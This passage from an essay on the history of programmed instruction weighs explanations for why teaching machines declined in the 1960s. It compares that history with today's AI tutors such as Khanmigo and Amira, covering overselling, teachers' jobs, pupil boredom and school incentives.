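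The decline of the programs, in books as well as machines, is harder to explain. The best count of titles comes from the United Kingdom, where the number peaked in 1966, and Molenda says the American market followed the same curve. A cause found only in American schools, such as the politics of their teachers' organisations, could not explain the British decline.

### Algebra in Roanoke

A successful classroom experiment in Roanoke, Virginia, helped make the method famous. Allen Calvin, a psychologist at nearby Hollins College, ran it in about 1960 with 34 eighth graders, who finished a one-year algebra course in six months, working 50 minutes a day with no homework. Time reported that 41 percent of them tested at ninth-grade level or better. When Calvin later retested 25 of the pupils, they averaged at least 90 percent of their first scores, a result he called "truly striking".

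Maltby wanted to know whether programs could make up for the shortage of mathematics teachers, but found little evidence behind such reports. The school superintendent had announced that the eighth graders learned without a teacher or textbooks, and that 43 percent of them beat the ninth-grade average on a national examination. About half of ninth graders would beat that average, so the eighth graders came close to pupils a year older. But there was no comparison group, and Maltby pointed out that the 43 percent could have been the brightest pupils, who might have done as well in any course.

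Encyclopaedia Britannica Films supplied the materials for the project and had a stake in the outcome. It also published glossy case histories from other schools. Maltby noticed that a teacher had helped the pupils in all but one of these. One teacher who had used the company's algebra program wrote, "I feel you need a strong teacher for this programme."

The full report on Roanoke had already been delayed once, and Maltby did not expect much from it. Maltby had also heard that programs had failed in several other Virginia school systems, and that people often talked of locking the machines in a cupboard after a year. Maltby called this gossip, but if it was true, some schools had lost patience by 1964, two years before publishers began to cut back.

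### Machines without programs, and promises without proof

Some schools may have stopped using the machines because they had few programs to run on them. A program for a full year's course cost as much as $75,000 to write and test, roughly $800,000 at today's prices, and Time reported that such programs were still scarce. Skinner's design used paper tape and Crowder's used microfilm, so a school that bought one could not use programs made for the other. An Act that paid for equipment may have encouraged schools to buy machines before thinking about the lessons.

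A shortage of programs can explain the disappointment in 1962 but not the decline after 1966. The number of titles had grown at an accelerating rate until then, and schools lost interest when the supply was at its greatest.

Overselling fits the timing better. In a 1954 film, Skinner said that, by a conservative estimate, an average pupil could cover twice as much material with a machine in the same time and with the same effort. Early reports seemed to support this. At the Collegiate School, a private boys' school in Manhattan, 74 students took two weeks to finish an abstract algebra course that used to take more than two months. But Eigen and Kenneth Komoski, who ran that course, wrote programs themselves. Audrey Watters, interviewed for NEA News' *The Far-Reaching Legacy of the First 'Teaching Machines'* (2021), says newspapers of the period went back to the same schools and quoted the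 same principal again and again. A superintendent who had read this coverage and then saw little or no gain, as in most trials, had reason to feel cheated.

Most schools that want an AI tutor already have the computers, and a language model can discuss nearly any school topic without someone writing a course first. But the risk of overselling remains. Susanna Loeb, who directs a tutoring research centre at Stanford University, said in LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (September 2026) that there was no solid research showing that AI tutoring can work at scale in the United States. The makers of Amira, a reading tutor used in several states, replied that theirs was the most consistently supported program of its kind. The research cited for their case is Kulik and Fletcher's review, which covers tutoring systems older than language models and found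 much smaller gains on standardised tests than on tests matched to the teaching.

### Teachers and their jobs

McDonald and colleagues report that many teachers felt programmed instruction was competing for their jobs. Program writers said they wanted to free teachers for more interesting work, but they also often said that teachers taught badly. Komoski told Time that "any teacher who can be replaced by a machine deserves to be replaced", which he may have meant as reassurance. Researchers found that a program's success in schools depended partly on the teacher's attitude to it, so teachers who felt threatened or insulted could make a program less effective.

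Watters thinks that accounts of teachers' resistance are overblown. Some teachers liked the idea of pupils working at their own pace, and others found that the machines did not fit the way they taught. Many objected to the sales pitch that a machine would let them manage a class of 60 instead of 20 or 25. This account comes from NEA News, which belongs to the National Education Association, the largest organisation of American teachers, and the association has an interest in this version of events. But other evidence supports it. The association's own audio-visual department published large collections of papers on teaching machines in 1960 and 1965, and by the late 1960s it was giving about a tenth of its annual convention to programmed instruction. According to Tröhler, the association also had a government contract to promote the 1958 Act.

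Mathematics teachers had little reason to fear for their jobs. In 1963 about 8,100 new ones entered American schools, when at least 11,200 were needed just to maintain existing numbers. The machines disappointed people who hoped they would let each teacher handle more students. Maltby describes a year-long trial in Norfolk, Virginia, with 195 fourth graders in six classes. The classes using programs did better in arithmetic, although Maltby doubted that the groups had been equal to begin with. But a teacher stayed in each of those classes and helped. The programs may have improved arithmetic somewhat, but they saved no teaching time, which was the benefit many administrators wanted to pay for.

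Teachers have more reason to worry about AI tutors, because a program that can hold a conversation can do more of their work than a printed frame could. Buying computers can also reduce teachers' pay. In 2011 Idaho passed a law requiring high-school students to take online classes, and planned to buy laptops and tablets with tens of millions of dollars taken from teachers' salaries. Teachers facing such a plan would have good reason to oppose the machines even if the machines taught well.

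But an AI tutor can fail even if teachers don't oppose it. If they let pupils choose whether to use it, as happened with Khanmigo, pupils will probably use it very little.

### Material that cost too much to change

A $75,000 program cost $75 per pupil if a thousand pupils used it and $1.50 if fifty thousand did. Publishers therefore needed to sell the same text widely and for a long time. McDonald and colleagues argue that schools were also under pressure to keep using the same material, because they wanted to recover their investment and any change in the syllabus could make a package obsolete. Some program writers also claimed their material was close to the best possible way to teach a subject, which left teachers no reason to alter it.

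The best evidence for this explanation is a 1964 study of schools by Edling and others, which McDonald and colleagues cite. Programs worked best where teachers combined them with other methods, changed them or switched to something else when a pupil was stuck. Many schools that used them rigidly ran into trouble because the material worked only in situations its writers had predicted.

This account doesn't explain why schools have kept textbooks, which are also expensive to write, the same for everyone and liable to go out of date. The difference is probably in how teachers use them. A teacher can explain a chapter differently, set half the exercises and ignore the rest. A program was supposed to explain the material and set the exercises itself, so a teacher who disagreed with it had to work against it.

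This cause applies least to AI tutors. A developer can change how a tutor behaves by rewriting its instructions, and the tutor can respond when a pupil asks something unexpected. Even retraining can be cheap, as it was for TutorRL, although TutorRL started from a model that another company had paid to build.

Schools in the 1960s complained that they could not alter the program. AI tutors are cheap to revise, but the company makes the revisions and need not ask the school, so schools may now be unable to keep a tutor the same. Google, for example, changed the model behind its tutor in the middle of the trial in Sierra Leone. A teacher who has learned where a tutor tends to make mistakes may find after a holiday that it makes them somewhere else.

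### Bored pupils

According to McDonald and colleagues, most of the historical record indicates that students soon tired of programmed instruction and came to dislike it, though some said they enjoyed it. Ohio State students who used Pressey's earlier machine told him that it did nothing to reduce the drudgery of taking tests. Even Time, in an enthusiastic article, conceded that two hours of programmed work at a stretch was enough for anyone.

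Some of the tedium of programmed instruction was unnecessary. In 1964 Pressey condensed 54 frames from a programmed psychology textbook by Holland and Skinner into an ordinary passage of about 360 words. Education students who read the passage learned as much as those who worked through the frames, in a fifteenth of the time. The experiment was short and Pressey was a rival of Skinner's, but the result suggests why a bright pupil might resent a program.

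Some slower pupils also complained about seeing their classmates get ahead, even though working at their own pace was meant to spare them this frustration.

One weakness of boredom as an explanation for the decline is that pupils do not choose what schools buy. Generations of pupils have disliked their textbooks without affecting sales. Boredom could matter only through the teacher, who had to keep a restless class at work and might decide that the programs were not worth the trouble. Pupils also could not avoid the program so easily, because a machine did not show the next frame until they had dealt with the last one.

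An AI tutor is usually easier to ignore, so boredom threatens it more directly. A pupil can finish an exercise without writing anything in the chat beside it, as most of those with Khanmigo did. Loeb told LA School Report that the researchers' "biggest finding is that the take-up is very low". The article also describes two children in New Mexico who encountered Amira in a summer reading program. When the girl stumbled over the word "usually", Amira had her repeat it and spend time on its definition, although she knew what it meant and had only failed to sound it out. Her brother refused to start after looking at the screen.

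A tutor that misjudges a child in this way may lose the child's cooperation for good. Better diagnosis would help, and newer models may well provide it. But the boy never gave the program a chance, so better replies could not have helped him.

### From behaviour to the mind

Schools may also have dropped the machines because psychologists changed their theory. From the late 1950s many of them turned from Skinner's study of behaviour to cognition, the mental processes by which people perceive, remember and reason. Jerome Bruner, who led a 1959 conference on school reform at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, wanted pupils to learn the "structure" of a subject, meaning its basic principles. Learning a long list of correct responses seems a poor way to do that. Meanwhile, the experiments on confirmation and step size had shown that Skinner was wrong about why programs worked.

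The dates do not fit well with the idea that schools dropped the machines because they were rejecting behaviourism. Bruner's conference took place before the boom had properly begun, and publishers brought out more programs every year for another seven years. Crowder's case is also hard to explain this way. His branching books came from practical experience of training, not from Skinner's psychology, and Time magazine counted him as the leader of a rival, anti-behaviourist school. If schools had been rejecting behaviourism, his books should have gained at Skinner's expense, but the whole genre declined.

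Tröhler, and McDonald and colleagues, doubt that the shift from behaviourism to cognitive psychology was as deep as it looked. Tröhler argues that experts defined both the behaviour that behaviourists tried to produce and the competencies that cognitive psychologists measured, so in both cases teachers carried out somebody else's plan. McDonald and colleagues add that cognitive theories still treat learning as the output of what goes into the learner.

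The change in psychology probably explains why researchers stopped studying programmed instruction and why the name became unfashionable, but it explains much less about why a school in Virginia put its machines away. A similar change poses little threat to AI tutors, since their makers did not derive them from a theory of learning. Companies improve language models mainly for customers other than schools, and will continue to do so whatever educational psychologists come to think.

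### Schools that had no use for speed

Skinner blamed the institutions. Hack Education (2015) quotes his 1976 preface to *Walden Two*, his novel about a planned community. In the preface he still maintained that programmed instruction could solve many educational problems, and he wrote that small communities would be the ideal place to use it, "free from interference by administrators, politicians, and organizations of teachers".

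Watters argues that schools have changed a great deal over the years, and blames business rather than resistance to change. The companies that Pressey and Skinner dealt with did not see how to make a profit from the machines. This explains the two inventors' troubles well, but it cannot explain why a field of nearly 200 companies shrank.

Skinner was more accurate about schools than about motives. The projects in Denver and on Long Island had shown that programs could change little unless a school reorganised its classes and routines. A comparison with the armed forces and industry shows why this mattered, since programmed instruction lasted longer among people who trained adults for work. In 1961 Air Force experiments found that programs saved a great deal of time and money, and military trainers and university researchers formed a group that became a national society the following year.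 The society, now called the International Society for Performance Improvement, eventually had more than 10,000 members in the United States, Canada and forty other countries. Its interests widened as it grew, so its size does not measure how many people used programs.

An employer who trains a technician in half the time saves half the wages paid during training. A school that teaches algebra in six months instead of nine still has the pupil for the other three months, and needs a teacher, a room and something else to teach. Speed was the machines' main benefit, but it was worth little to schools, so their reluctance to pay much for it was not necessarily the timidity or obstruction that Skinner supposed.

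AI tutors face almost the same difficulty. A tutor can adapt to each pupil, but if the whole class moves to the next chapter on Monday, pupils who finished early gain little and those who needed longer don't get to finish. The remedial sessions in Tennessee were an exception, because pupils could leave once they had caught up, so learning faster was of some use to them and the school.

Schools can also drop an AI tutor more easily than they could drop teaching machines, because they generally pay for a service and not for equipment. They also have new reasons to do so. Skinner's machine kept pupils' answers on a strip of paper, while Amira records children's voices to test their reading. New Mexico required schools to assess their youngest pupils with Amira three times a year. After parents objected to the recordings, the state allowed districts to use another assessment. In August 2026 the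 public schools in Las Cruces switched off the recording and announced that they would also stop using Amira's tutoring program. The company says it does not use the recordings for commercial purposes.

### Four assumptions

McDonald and colleagues argue that four assumptions contributed to the end of programmed instruction, and that the online courses of their time were based on the same four.

Determinism is the belief that natural laws govern everything a person does. On this view, the right material will produce learning, and a student who fails was given the wrong material. Materialism holds that only physical things are real, or at least worth studying, which led writers to count only visible behaviour as learning. Social efficiency is the aim of teaching more in less time and at less cost. Technological determinism is the belief that technology is the most important force behind social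 change, so a school that gets the machine can expect to improve.

Each assumption led to a familiar fault. Determinism encouraged overprompting, materialism encouraged trite objectives, the desire for efficiency favoured standard packages that nobody could alter, and faith in technology encouraged extravagant promises.

This is a persuasive account of why programs had the faults they had, but a weaker explanation of why schools gave them up. Writers held the same assumptions in 1958, when interest was growing, and in 1970, when it had collapsed, so the assumptions cannot by themselves explain the change. Schools might have taken several years to discover the faults, which would explain the delay. In that case, though, schools gave up the programs because teachers and pupils were disappointed, and the assumptions were only an indirect cause.

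Other cases also suggest that a method can survive for a long time with these assumptions in it. The Air Force shared all four, and programs suited it. Direct Instruction scripts the teacher's words and judges lessons by what children visibly do, yet it outlasted the programs. McDonald and colleagues warned in 2005 that the assumptions threatened the long-term viability of online courses, but that prediction has not come true so far, and schools adopted such courses on a massive scale during the pandemic. Necessity explains much of that adoption, and Watters thinks a lot of the technology is still not very good.

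The argument is more useful as a list of things to check in a tutor, and determinism is the most revealing one. In reinforcement learning with a simulated student, determinism is nearly true, because the student's weights are fixed and, apart from some randomness, its answers follow from the conversation it has been given. The training can therefore attribute the whole result to the tutor. A real pupil may decide not to read a reply, which makes a good explanation look like a bad one. McDonald and colleagues recommend that designers give learners real choices and responsibility for their own work. Studies in which students learned more when they chose their own problems with guidance support that advice, whether or not determinism is true.

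### What the schools kept

Watters argues that the ideas outlived the machines. Advocates now say "personalized" instead of "individualized", but they still promise that a device will let every child learn at the right pace, and they still claim that schools are failing and cannot change without it. Tröhler similarly argues that when the machines disappointed people, reformers changed the devices but kept the idea of education as a system that experts can steer.

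Any private tutor lets students learn at their own pace and corrects them quickly, so a product that does the same need not descend from Skinner's work. Programmed instruction's influence is easier to show in how such products are made, because the program writers' routine of trying out material and revising it became a general method for designing courses. Molenda adds that programmed instruction heavily influenced computer-assisted instruction.

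Programmed instruction ended as a product with its own name and its own place in the timetable, but parts of it went into other products that schools did buy. If the same happens with AI tutors, whether schools keep a particular tutor may be the wrong question to ask. AI tutors are already being built into other products. Khanmigo is a panel on an exercise site, and Google's tutor is a mode inside a general chatbot. A district could drop either one and still have a language model explaining fractions in the next program it buys.

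Whether teachers would welcome that depends partly on who controls it. Watters defends the Luddites, the English textile workers famous for breaking machines, arguing that they used machines themselves and objected to losing control of their work to the factories. A teacher who can decide when the tutor speaks, what it may give away and which topics it covers has something like the control those workers had before the factories. Edling's schools, where teachers changed the programs or set them aside when they needed to, had the best results, even though the technology made both difficult.
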